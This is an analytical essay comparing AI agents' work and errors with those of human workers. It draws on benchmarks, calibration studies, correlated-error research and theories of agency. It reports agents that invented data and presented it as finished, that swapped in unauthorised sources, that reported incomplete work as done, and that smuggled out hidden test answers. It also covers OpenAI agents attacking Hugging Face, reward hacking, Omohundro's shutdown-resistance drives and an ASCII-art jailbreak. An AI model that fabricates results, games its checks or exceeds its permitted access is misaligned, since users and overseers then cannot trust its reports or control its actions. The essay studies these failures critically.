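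Wang and colleagues suggest that language models may be better at editing symbols than at adjusting pixels. If so, code is a sensible choice, and it's better than the mouse for cleaning ten thousand rows of data. But somebody who generates a slide from code has to open it to notice that a text box covers the title, which somebody dragging the box would see at once. This is presumably why the people in the study checked their intermediate results more often when they worked through programs. Agents work through programs almost all the time, so they depend on deliberate checks. They did make some, but often only to confirm that a file existed or to look at its contents.

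People also reread the instructions partway through long tasks, which the agents didn't do. This may only be because people remember details less well, but rereading can also settle what an ambiguous instruction means before they act on it. Some people did useful things that nobody had asked for. Two of the three who designed the landing page made it work on phones and tablets as well as laptops, while every agent's version worked only on a laptop.

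### When a step fails

An agent asked to copy figures from scanned bills into a spreadsheet failed to extract them, so it filled the sheet with plausible numbers and delivered it as finished. Its written reasoning didn't mention the substitution either. In another task, the user had supplied companies' annual reports, but the agent had trouble getting numbers out of a PDF and used reports it found on the web instead. This may have done little harm because annual reports are public, but an agent couldn't replace a firm's private accounts by searching the web.

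Wang and colleagues think training may encourage this if it rewards agents for producing an output without checking how they produced it. In a follow-up experiment, they returned to the bills task and gave the agent a description of how people had done it, which was to open the bills one at a time, write down the figures and combine them at the end. The agent then did the task correctly, so it had been able to read the bills but lacked the right procedure. In Firestone's terms, its first attempt was a performance failure that hid some competence. The same kind of help made no difference on a data-analysis task where the agent had got stuck looking for files, probably because it already had the right plan but couldn't carry it out.

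Overall, the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the people's. Some failures were mundane, such as grouping entries by date when the instructions didn't call for it, or not converting a text file into a Word document.

### Speed, cost and the effect on people's own work

On the tasks that both completed, agents took 88.3% less time, or about seven minutes for every hour a person spent. They also took 96.4% fewer actions, but that comparison means little, because an agent may write a whole file in one action while a person may type only a short phrase.

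The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task. OpenHands cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude, which is 90% to 96% less, but those prices don't include checking the work. If an employer sends every task to the Claude version, pays a person a quarter of the usual fee to check each result, and pays the full fee to redo the half that fail, the average task costs $2.39 + $6.20 + $12.40, or about $21. The saving shrinks to 15%. These assumptions are invented, but they show that the saving depends much more on the failure rate and the cost of checking than on the price of the agent.

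About a quarter of the human workflows involved AI tools. Most of the people who used them did so for a single step, such as getting ideas for a logo, and were 24.3% faster than people who worked without AI. The rest handed over the whole task and were 17.7% slower, because they spent their time reviewing and debugging what the AI produced. Their workflows also differed more from those of people who used no AI, with 40.3% alignment compared with 76.8% for people who used AI for one step.

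The slowdown is weak evidence because it rests on about three people. AI tools appeared in 24.5% of 48 workflows, or about twelve, and in about a quarter of those the person handed over the task. These people chose to hand it over, and Wang and colleagues suspect that they were less expert to begin with, which could explain the slowdown even if AI didn't cause it. The 24.3% gain rests on about nine people and has the same self-selection problem.

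A more deliberate division of labour worked well in a small trial. Manus had failed a data-analysis task because it got stuck finding the files. When a person found the files first, Manus completed the analysis correctly, and the work took 68.7% less time than the person took alone.

### Work that a client would accept

A program graded most of this work against a list of checkpoints. Clients are stricter, since they can reject a logo that meets every item in the brief. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) tested whether agents' work would satisfy a client. The benchmark, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, consists of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio production, game development and data analysis. Freelancers supplied the brief, input files and finished work for each project. The median project had taken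 11.5 hours and cost $200, and a few had taken over 100 hours.

Three evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the commissioned work. They can spend up to 20 minutes on a project and take 11 on average. They agreed 94.4% of the time, though agreement is easier when nearly all the agents' work fails. The researchers first tried detailed rubrics for each project but dropped them because an agent's design could satisfy the rubric and still fall below a professional standard.

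In the first round, the best agent met the standard on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% in July 2026. Welingelichte Kringen's Dutch news article *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) gives the latest ranking, from 10 November.

| Results published | Best agent | Projects at the required standard |
|---|---|---|
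| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% (6 of 240) |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% (38 of 240) |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% (99 of 240) |

Fable 5.2 is far ahead of the other models. Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 21.3%, and GPT-6 Astra, which missed only one problem in the hardest part of FrontierMath, scored 20.8%.

Better models are only part of the reason for the rise. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports an original spending limit of $30 per project. By July the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised their work. How much each change contributed is unclear, but the rise from 6 projects to 99 is too large for the budget alone to explain.

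In roughly 400 evaluations of the 2025 agents, 45.6% of deliverables were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete, 17.6% had corrupt or unusable files and 14.8% were inconsistent. Some had more than one fault. One video lasted 8 seconds when the client had asked for 8 minutes, and one house looked different from one view to the next. Agents did best at sound effects, logos, advertisements, written reports and interactive charts.

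By July the faults were often subtler. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone, and Fable 5 produced a good likeness with crudely rounded prongs. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered a handsome picture and an untextured, misshapen 3D model. The picture was supposed to show the 3D model, but GPT-5.5 had made it with an image generator. This is the same kind of substitution as the invented bills, but by a much newer AI model.

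Center for AI Safety researchers found that agents' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects took people longer to complete. Agents couldn't transcribe a piece of music, which is quick for a skilled musician, but they finished some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. Similarly, short desktop tasks weren't always easy for agents.

Even a score of 100% wouldn't mean that agents could replace freelancers, because the benchmark leaves out work that involves talking to the client or working in a team. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, add that the benchmark's projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, which whole jobs usually aren't. However, the human standard may be a little high, because many of the projects are samples that freelancers chose from their own past work, and people tend to choose their better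 pieces. Another freelancer with the same brief would presumably fail to match some of them.

### Execution and judgement

Across these comparisons, agents are often good at carrying out a procedure and worse at judging what matters and whether the result is good. The same pattern appears in research. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results, so the failure lay in the research. Two cases are very few, and an author may judge someone else's answer to their own question harshly.

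Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined how hundreds of OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The three investigators had six days on site to study more than a thousand transcripts and a message board with over 70,000 messages and files. Reading just the transcripts would have meant more than fifty a day for each of them, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol agents. The agents covered more material than people could have read in that time, but they also made errors that the investigators think a reasonable human researcher would mostly have avoided. This is an impression from use, and no human team did the same analysis, but the investigators had good reason to notice mistakes because their conclusions depended on the agents' work.

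Agents also overrate finished work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and calibrated it on older models, so that it passed about as many of their projects as human evaluators did. It was far too lenient on newer models, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when people passed 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's when people passed 8.33%. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order. The researchers attribute the inflated pass rates to the judge's poor computer use. Seeing that the bathroom picture is fake, for example, requires opening the 3D project and inspecting the geometry. If they are right, some of what looks like poor judgement is a failure to carry out the necessary checks.

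The same researchers found that agents were too optimistic about their own output and rarely examined it critically. Results improved when a separate critic agent opened the files, compared them with the brief as a demanding client would, and sent the work back for revision. This is further evidence that the weakness can be partly fixed, since an agent can evidently find at least some faults when asked to look for them.

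Another possible explanation is that agents lack the unwritten knowledge that long-serving staff have. Epoch AI tested agents on jobs that its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and the agents had to gather context for themselves. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, judged the results as they would judge a colleague's. The highest-scoring agents, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% of the rubric. In November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of six models, including the two in the title, met the standard for an employee. Fable 5.2 can therefore satisfy a reasonable client on two freelance projects in five but still fall short of that standard. The difference may come from how much the brief leaves out, though Epoch's standard could also be stricter.

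There are good counter-examples. Some of the 99 projects that Fable 5.2 completed to a professional standard presumably needed taste as well as technique. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a newsletter essay based on early access to the model, describes a request to turn a tiny USB keyboard with a few lit keys into a games console. Fable 5.2 worked out how to control the keys from the code of two existing apps, then wrote six games that suited the hardware and were fun to play. Asked to launch a business that would earn $20,000 in a year, it screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sales staff which park and water projects local governments are about to fund. It read the public agendas of 201 of those governments for the first issue. Choosing among 22 ideas takes some judgement, although it is too early to tell from sales whether the judgement was good. In the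 Hugging Face attack, one agent complained of duplicated effort and assigned work to hundreds of others, which is much of a manager's job.

The essay concludes that the remaining gaps are no longer simple errors, which makes them harder to describe. But judgement seems to be improving less steadily than execution. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi describes OpenAI's newest model as able to solve extremely hard problems but poor at working out what the user wanted, a fault he thought models no longer had. He also finds it very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. Both accounts are commentators' impressions of newly released models. Still, these two leading models came out within weeks of each other, and they would be unlikely to differ so much if poor judgement were inherent in language models. Training and scaffolds probably explain much of the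 difference.

For now, the split between agents' execution and judgement makes good formatting a less reliable sign of careful work than it is with people. Wang and colleagues note that careful formatting makes readers trust a document and the person behind it. That trust is often reasonable with human workers, because someone who took care with the fonts usually took some care with the figures. An agent can produce the same formatting in seconds, whether or not anything has checked the figures. For example, the invented bill data came in an ordinary Excel sheet, and the best-looking picture of GPT-5.5's bathroom was the only one that didn't come from its model.

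## Whether agents make the same kinds of mistakes as people

Organisations catch human mistakes with safeguards based on roughly when and how people go wrong. Casinos rotate their dealers, surgical teams count their instruments, and bookkeepers enter every sum twice. These safeguards help with AI agents only if agents go wrong in similar ways. In their *IEEE Spectrum* essay *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue that language models mostly go wrong in different ways.

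Some writers see four differences between human and model mistakes. People err at the edge of their knowledge, and their errors cluster, so one mistake in calculus suggests others. They err more when tired or distracted, and those who get calculus wrong will often admit they don't know it. A model's errors are spread across topics and come at seemingly random times. It might be as likely to claim that cabbages eat goats as to get a calculus question wrong, and it is just as confident when it is wrong as when it is right.

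The essay dates from January 2025. Later research supports one of its important points, that models often fail where a person wouldn't expect them to. But their errors are much less random than the essay suggests, and the better models can predict to some extent when they are likely to be wrong.

### Where the errors fall

GPT-5 consistently failed some of METR's two-hour tasks and consistently passed others, and different models tend to find the same things difficult. If errors were random, a model would often pass on a second attempt at a task it had failed, and different models would fail on different tasks. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models on 400 puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, an earlier benchmark in the same series as the ARC-AGI-3 games. A solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works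 out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

The researchers tested two reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, and ran the second at low, medium and high reasoning effort. They used a rank correlation to check whether puzzles that were hard for one solver were also hard for another, where 1 means the same order of difficulty and 0 means no relationship. The correlation was 0.49 to 0.82 between pairs of model set-ups, but only 0.30 to 0.34 between people and the models. Three of the four set-ups use the same model, which probably explains some of the agreement among them, but the gap is still wide.

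So models' knowledge does have limits, but not where people would expect them. This fits the desktop tests, in which agents that could do much harder things failed because of a drifting pop-up window. A manager who checks only the parts of a job that people find difficult will miss some of the agent's errors.

One can also compare the wrong answers themselves. For multiple-choice questions, *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) asks whether a model that errs picks the same wrong option as most students. But a fixed list of options limits which errors can appear. ARC puzzles have no such list, because the solver fills in the grid cell by cell, and LeGris and colleagues used this to search for the rule behind each wrong grid:

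1. They start with a short program that solves the puzzle correctly.
2. A language model looks at the wrong grid and proposes changes to a few lines of the program.
3. They run each altered program and keep it only if it produces exactly that wrong grid.

Programs reproduced about half of the human errors and 51.5% to 62.8% of the models' errors, depending on the set-up. In one puzzle, the correct rule is to colour the least common shape red and the others blue. The most frequent wrong answer coloured the rightmost shape red, which fits the first two examples but not the third. Relying on the wrong feature in this way was the most common kind of error in every model set-up and among people, where it accounted for 45.2% of the reproduced errors. Both people and models tended to adopt rules simpler than the correct one, and GPT-OSS-120B simplified most at its lowest reasoning effort.

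The researchers then trained classifiers to tell human errors from model errors on the same puzzle. For the two set-ups that were more accurate than people, the classifiers didn't reliably beat chance. Some small differences remained, with models more often using arithmetic that the puzzle didn't need and people more often skipping a single step of drawing or colouring.

This is good evidence that people and models can misunderstand a rule in similar ways, even if on different puzzles. It is weaker evidence about carelessness, because the researchers filtered the human data to favour conceptual errors over procedural ones. About half of the remaining errors matched no program, and people and models could differ most on those.

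Schneier and Sanders concede several similarities between people's mistakes and models' mistakes. One is that small changes in the wording of a question can greatly change a model's answer, as pollsters know they can with people. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that changing a single word in everyday reasoning problems could raise or lower the accuracy of both people and models. Individual participants were broadly consistent, so random guessing couldn't fully explain their errors. Different models also made much the same errors as each other. Human knowledge is evidently patchier than the idea of a single edge between what a person knows and doesn't know suggests.

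Models also tend to guess familiar names, such as "America", when a less common one is correct, much as people rely on whatever comes to mind first. Some tricks that get a model to break its rules, such as saying that the request is only a joke, would also work on a person. But researchers got a model to answer dangerous questions by spelling out words in ASCII art (pictures made of typed characters), which would not get a human expert to give away a bomb recipe.

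### Long tasks instead of tired workers

A casino dealer makes more mistakes after too long at the same task. An agent doesn't tire in that way, but it can still get worse within a session as the history grows. Schneier and Sanders note that some models remember the beginning and end of a long document better than the middle, although training on more examples of finding facts in long texts has helped. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agent failures, sorts these failures into six groups, including losing track of the state of the work over a long run.

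An agent's errors therefore depend on something like how long it has been working. A fresh session can help an agent as a break helps a person, but a person comes back remembering the task, while the agent has lost whatever the scaffold didn't save. A supervisor who checks people's work more closely when it was done late on a Friday has no reason to do that with an agent, and would do better to check the work it did when its history was long.

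### Whether a model can tell that it may be wrong

The claim about confidence is the easiest of the four to test, because one can ask a model how likely its answer is to be right and then count how often it is. A well-calibrated model is right on 80% of the questions for which it states 80% confidence. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models on six sets of questions. Over a set, they define:

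overconfidence = average stated confidence − share of answers that are right

The models were overconfident on average, stating 88% confidence but answering correctly 79% of the time. They were too confident on hard questions and not confident enough on easy ones. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people do the same, and call it the hard-easy effect.

Michael and colleagues designed a test in which only the difficulty changes. The test gives a model a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the person's age at death and states the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the real chance. On average, the models stated a 34.2% chance of being within one year, when the real chance was 9.6%, and an 80.5% chance of being within 20 years, when the real chance was 92.0%.

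Reasoning models did much better than the others. Their confidence on this test averaged 53.5% against a real chance of 54.2%, and the correlation between the two was 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the other models. Models are therefore no longer equally confident whether they are right or wrong, at least when asked for a number. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better still.

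People are often overconfident too, so they don't set a very demanding standard for agents. *CogBias* (2026), which uses findings about people as a baseline for measuring bias in models, cites a classic result that people who say they are 98% or 99% sure are often right less than 80% of the time.

The similarity to people may be superficial, though. Michael and colleagues point out that confidence which tracks accuracy imperfectly will tend to be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones, whatever produces it. The hard-easy effect is therefore weak evidence that models and people judge their own answers in a similar way. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025), an older comparison of GPT-4o with human participants, also found that models' confidence responded much less than people's to task difficulty.

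Knowing that a question is hard is also different from knowing that one can't answer it. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) found that a model's estimates of difficulty predicted another model's performance about as well as its own. An accountant who says "I don't know Dutch tax law" is describing a gap in her own knowledge that her Dutch colleague doesn't share. The life-table test can't be used to distinguish these two kinds of knowledge, because a model could do well on it just by recognising that a one-year margin is narrow.

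*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further, arguing that language models have no metacognition, meaning they can't monitor their own thinking, and that a model which writes "I'm not sure" is only producing a likely phrase. This may be right about what happens inside the model, but a correlation of 0.94 is useful to a supervisor either way. The paper also claims that a model can't refrain from judging, which seems too strong, since a model can write that it doesn't know.

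In practice, models seldom express doubt unprompted. Michael and colleagues found only 54 answers, out of tens of thousands, in which a model hedged with words such as "maybe", though their prompt did ask for a definite answer. At work, nobody asks an agent for a probability at each step. The agent that invented figures for bills it couldn't read gave no sign of doubt, whereas a person would probably have asked for better scans.

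*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) distinguishes how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy from how well that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. This distinction helps in deciding what to do about overconfidence. A model whose confidence was always 99% when it was wrong and 100% when it was right would be badly calibrated, but its user could still spot every error. Poor calibration is fairly easy to correct by adjusting the numbers. If a model's confidence is 80% for every answer and it is right 80% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell from the confidence which answers to check.

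### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

Safety specialists sort human errors into classes because different classes need different remedies. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*, the psychologist James Reason starts from what the person intended. In a *slip*, the plan is right but the action isn't, as when a doctor means to prescribe 0.5 milligrams and writes 5. A *lapse* is a failure of memory, as when a nurse forgets a dose and gives it late. A *mistake* is a faulty plan, which may come from applying the wrong rule or from having no rule for an unfamiliar situation.

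A *violation* is a deliberate departure from a procedure. HSE, the UK's workplace safety regulator, stresses that violations are rarely malicious and that people usually commit them to get the job done.

Agent failures fit these classes unevenly.

| Agent failure | Nearest human class |
|---|---|
| Drops an instruction from earlier in the task | Lapse |
| Calls a tool that doesn't exist | Slip, or a mistake about which tools are available |
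| Invents a result | None fits well |
| Reports unfinished work as finished | Lapse or violation |
| Gets a high score by an unintended route | Violation, or a mistake from a bad rule |

Of the agent failures, lost instructions most closely resemble human mistakes. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), which sorts agent failures by where they appear in a run, has one category for essential information missing from the model's input and separate ones for overlooking context and not following instructions. If the scaffold has cut an instruction from the history, the agent has forgotten it in much the same sense as a person who forgets to post a letter. If the instruction is still there word for word, the failure is more like that of an inspector who looks at a defect and doesn't see it, which Reason counts as a failure of recognition.

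People and language models may make slips for a similar reason. Reason estimates that in about 40% of absent-minded slips, a strong habit takes over. In 1982, a bus driver in Wales took a double-decker under a low railway bridge on a route he normally drove in a single-decker, and six people died. Reason's general rule is that when people lack something they need for the correct action, such as attention or knowledge, they fall back on a response that is frequent, familiar and suited to the context. This would also fairly describe what pretraining teaches a language model to do. GPT-4 succeeded with ciphers whose answers were likely sentences but often failed when the answers were unlikely ones, as Reason's rule would predict.

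The same tendency may explain invented results. When an agent can't read the amount on a bill, the most likely next entry in a column of amounts is another plausible amount. A person filling in the column would notice that she hadn't read the bill. If she entered a figure anyway, she would know she was making it up, and her employer would treat it as fraud rather than error. The agent's written reasoning contained no sign that it knew it was inventing a figure, so the case resembles fraud, but there is no evidence of the intent to deceive that defines fraud.

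The remedy that works for an error can indicate what kind of error it was. HSE recommends training in good procedures for mistakes, but warns that training can't eliminate slips and lapses, which call for better design. The agent handled the bills correctly once it had a description of how people did it, which suggests that its original error was a mistake in HSE's sense. That doesn't explain why the agent invented figures instead of reporting that it was stuck.

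False reports of completion are harder to classify. Reason describes people who believe they have finished a plan and later find that they left something out. Some agents' reports may be like this, and *Diagnosing with Insights* includes "premature termination" among its categories. Others look more like those of a worker who signs off on a check he never did. Readers can't tell which kind it is from the report alone, and either kind can stay hidden for a long time. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) studied failures in a working agent system that no automatic detector caught and that operators discovered hours to months later.

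Reward hacking looks most like a violation. If training rewards an agent whenever a ledger balances, the agent can earn the reward by correcting the entries or by posting the difference to a miscellaneous account. Posting the difference is much easier, so the agent may learn to do it every time.

Accountants do this too. One may know it is wrong but want to go home, which makes it a violation. Another may have learned it from a previous boss as the normal way to close the books, which makes it a rule-based mistake. Reason gives a similar example from the Clapham rail disaster, where a technician habitually bent old wires back instead of removing them. An agent could resemble either accountant. When GPT-5.6 Sol smuggled out hidden tests during METR's evaluation, several of its steps served only to get at the answers, which makes a bad habit a less likely explanation. But a violation requires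 knowing the rule and choosing to break it, and behaviour is only indirect evidence of that.

This is the main difficulty in applying Reason's classes to agents. His first question is whether the person intended the action, and investigators can usually ask them. An agent may write out its plan, but that plan can omit the step that matters, as it did with the bills. HSE accepts that even some human errors don't fall into a single category.

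Reason's classes also describe the errors of individuals, but some agent failures arise from how agents interact. *When Errors Become Narratives* summarises the best-known classification of these failures, by Cemri and colleagues, who examined more than 1,600 records of agents working in groups. They found 14 types of failure in three categories: poor specification of the task, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking of the result. All three also occur in human workplaces, so groups of agents may resemble organisations more closely than single agents resemble people.

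### Correlated errors

Reason also describes error traps, situations that keep producing the same error in different people. Models have error traps too, and they seem to share many of them. Two actors have correlated errors if they go wrong on the same items more often than they would by chance. Correlated errors matter whenever one actor checks the other.

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of the faults in a set of accounts. If their misses are independent, both miss a given fault with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If their misses are correlated, let p be each reviewer's miss rate and r the correlation between their misses. The chance that both miss a fault is then:

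P(both miss) = p² + r·p(1 − p)

When r is 0.6, this comes to 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.064, so 64 out of 1,000 faults get past both reviewers instead of 10. The second reviewer catches only about a third of the faults the first one missed, rather than the expected nine-tenths. If r is 1, the second reviewer catches none of them.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how similar different models' errors are. They used existing results from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

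| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. One pair with no publicly stated connection, from Google and Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

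The 60% that Kim and colleagues found on HELM is how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. The correlation r in the reviewer example instead describes whether two reviewers go wrong on the same items. Both matter for checking. If two models give different wrong answers, a person can at least see that they disagree and look into it. On HELM, that would happen in only about 40% of the cases where both were wrong.

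Random guessing is also a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others to anyone who half understands the question. When the official answer is wrong, good models will be marked wrong together for giving the right one. This could explain part of why agreement rises with accuracy, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, given how large the gaps are.

Kim and colleagues found that when one model graded others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked an answer as correct whenever it had made the same error. It especially overrated models from its own company. In a simulated job market, 20 firms were hiring for the same job, and each interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. Random rankings would have left only about 0.3% of applicants without an interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants,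 around 20% got none. Some of that is reasonable, since a weak applicant should do badly everywhere, but an applicant whom one model underrates will have trouble finding a firm whose model doesn't.

People's errors are correlated as well, especially when they trained together or work under the same boss. The scale is new with agents, because every copy of a model has the same weaknesses, and even models from rival companies are less independent than one might expect. People and models agreed only weakly on which ARC puzzles were hard, so a competent person is likely to catch more of a model's errors than an equally accurate second model would. However, puzzles are very different from accounts, so this result may not carry over, and the advantage would shrink if the person simply trusted the agent's work.

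### Incoherence

Copies of a model don't always make the same error. In Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, researchers ran the same model many times on each task to find out how much of its error was consistent and how much changed from one attempt to the next. They used a standard result from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

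Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their own average. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Suppose the true value of an item in the accounts is 100, and an agent estimates it many times. Its answers average 90, with a standard deviation of 20. The bias is 10, so bias² is 100. The variance is 20², or 400. The total error is the sum of the two, 500, and incoherence is the variance's share of it, 400/500, or 0.8. The table compares this agent with two others.

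| Agent | Average answer | Standard deviation | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 20 | 100 | 400 | 500 | 0.80 |
| B | 70 | 5 | 900 | 25 | 925 | 0.03 |
| C | 99 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 0.90 |

Agent B makes nearly the same error every time, so a reviewer who had seen a few of its answers could correct the rest by adding 30. That wouldn't work for Agent A, whose errors vary, but averaging its answers helps. The average of 16 independent answers has a variance of 400/16, or 25, which reduces the total error from 500 to 125. Averaging more answers would not reduce it below 100, because they all share the same bias.

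Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all of which are now well behind the best models. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software repairs that a set of tests could check, and questions designed to reveal unsafe attitudes. They usually ran each task at least 30 times. They adapted the formula to answers that aren't numbers, for instance by recording which tests each attempt at a software repair passed.

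Incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions, across all the tasks and models. Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty alone could explain this. The researchers therefore also split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. Accuracy was similar in both, but the errors in the longer half were more incoherent, meaning that they varied more. This is a little different from human fatigue, which makes people err more often.

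Model size had a less consistent effect. As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed about the same or rose slightly. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, which means they learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

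From this, the study concludes that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That conclusion has drawn much criticism. RobertM, a commentator on the forum LessWrong, argues in *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that incoherence in this sense has little to do with the ordinary meaning of the word. It measures a share of the error rather than the amount. Agent C in the table is by far the most accurate of the three and also the most incoherent. A superintelligence that almost never failed could have an incoherence close to 1 and still pursue a harmful goal very effectively. He adds that in most of the experiments larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones.

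A reply on the paper's behalf accepted that the term "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for superintelligence. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" instead. In an updated blog post, Hägele and colleagues say that error-incoherence has an inconsistent relationship with model intelligence and that its link with long tasks is their most robust finding.

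*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that this finding may reflect the questions more than the models. Perhaps a short line of reasoning can plausibly lead to only one or two of the answers, while a long one can lead to any of them, so answers would vary more after longer reasoning no matter who was answering. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure treats at least three kinds of failure as one, though they have different causes and remedies.

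RobertM is right that the results are little evidence about superintelligence. The objection about the questions is plausible, but it matters less to somebody supervising an agent today. They need to know that errors on long tasks are hard to predict from earlier ones, whatever the reason. The study doesn't show that agents are less coherent than people. Its only human comparison is a survey in which one group ranked AI models, animals, well-known people and organisations by intelligence, and another ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent, but these rankings are only impressions. A direct test would be awkward, because a person who answers the same question 30 times remembers her earlier answers.

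The study also provides little evidence about reward hacking. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the gap between the model's behavior and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what its developers wanted. Reward hacking belongs to the second kind, and the researchers believe there was very little of that kind in their tasks, which have clear right answers. Where the objective is badly specified, they expect this second kind of bias to dominate as models improve and other errors shrink. In the ledger example, a better agent would find the miscellaneous account more reliably. Comparing the results of 16 runs wouldn't help, because the books would balance every time.

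## Whether agents pursue goals as people do

An accountant who hides a discrepancy in a miscellaneous account wants something, perhaps to go home or to please her boss, and an employer who learns what it is can guess what she will do next month. An AI agent that hides the same discrepancy behaves as though it wanted the books to balance, but it isn't clear what "wanted" means here, or whether it helps predict anything except that the agent will make the books balance again. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed three main answers. The best test of these so far is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

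### The intentional stance

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that a system really does have beliefs and desires if people can reliably predict its behavior by treating it as rational, because having them consists in nothing more. To make such a prediction, people work out what the system ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, and then expect it to act rationally. Dennett calls this the intentional stance. For example, someone playing against a chess computer can assume that it wants to win and knows the rules, and so expect a good move. Predicting the move from the physics of the computer's circuits or the design of its program would take far too long.

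Treating something as an agent with beliefs and goals is useful when it gives predictions that would be hard to get otherwise. Saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is doesn't help, because everybody already expected it to stay there. The most revealing predictions concern false beliefs. If an agent acts on its beliefs, a mistaken belief should cause a particular, predictable error.

The main objection is that very different things can behave alike. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in a vast list of sensible conversations. From the intentional stance, it would seem as intelligent as a person. Dennett replied that such a list would be too large to exist, so any real machine that talks sensibly must be doing something cleverer. That seems right, but it leaves open what the machine is doing, and two agents that have behaved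 alike so far may behave differently in a new situation.

### The optimiser

Computer scientists often describe an agent as an optimiser, a system that scores possible outcomes and picks the action with the best expected score. If U(o) is the score of outcome o, and P(o | a) is the chance that action a leads to it, the optimiser chooses the action with the highest value of:

EU(a) = sum over all outcomes o of P(o | a) × U(o)

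In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that capable optimisers would tend to develop the same few drives whatever they were optimising for, unless their designers counteracted those drives. They would acquire resources, protect and improve themselves, and keep their goals from changing, because each of these helps with almost any goal. His example is a chess-playing robot. Even without malice or a fear of death, it would have a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't win games while it is off, and to break into other machines, because more computing power would help it play better.

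We should therefore expect an optimiser to collect access and information before it has a use for them, keep working as long as it has any chance of improving its score, and ignore anything the score doesn't measure.

Any behaviour maximises some score, such as one that gives full marks for doing exactly what the agent did, so this account is empty until somebody specifies the score without looking at the behaviour first. Training doesn't settle what the score is, because a model may not end up pursuing the reward itself, much as evolution favoured people who had descendants but produced people who like sugar and use contraception. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a small example from GPT-5.1. On about 5% of unrelated queries, the model silently opened a calculator and added one and one. This habit served no goal, and apparently arose because training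 had somehow rewarded the model for using the calculator.

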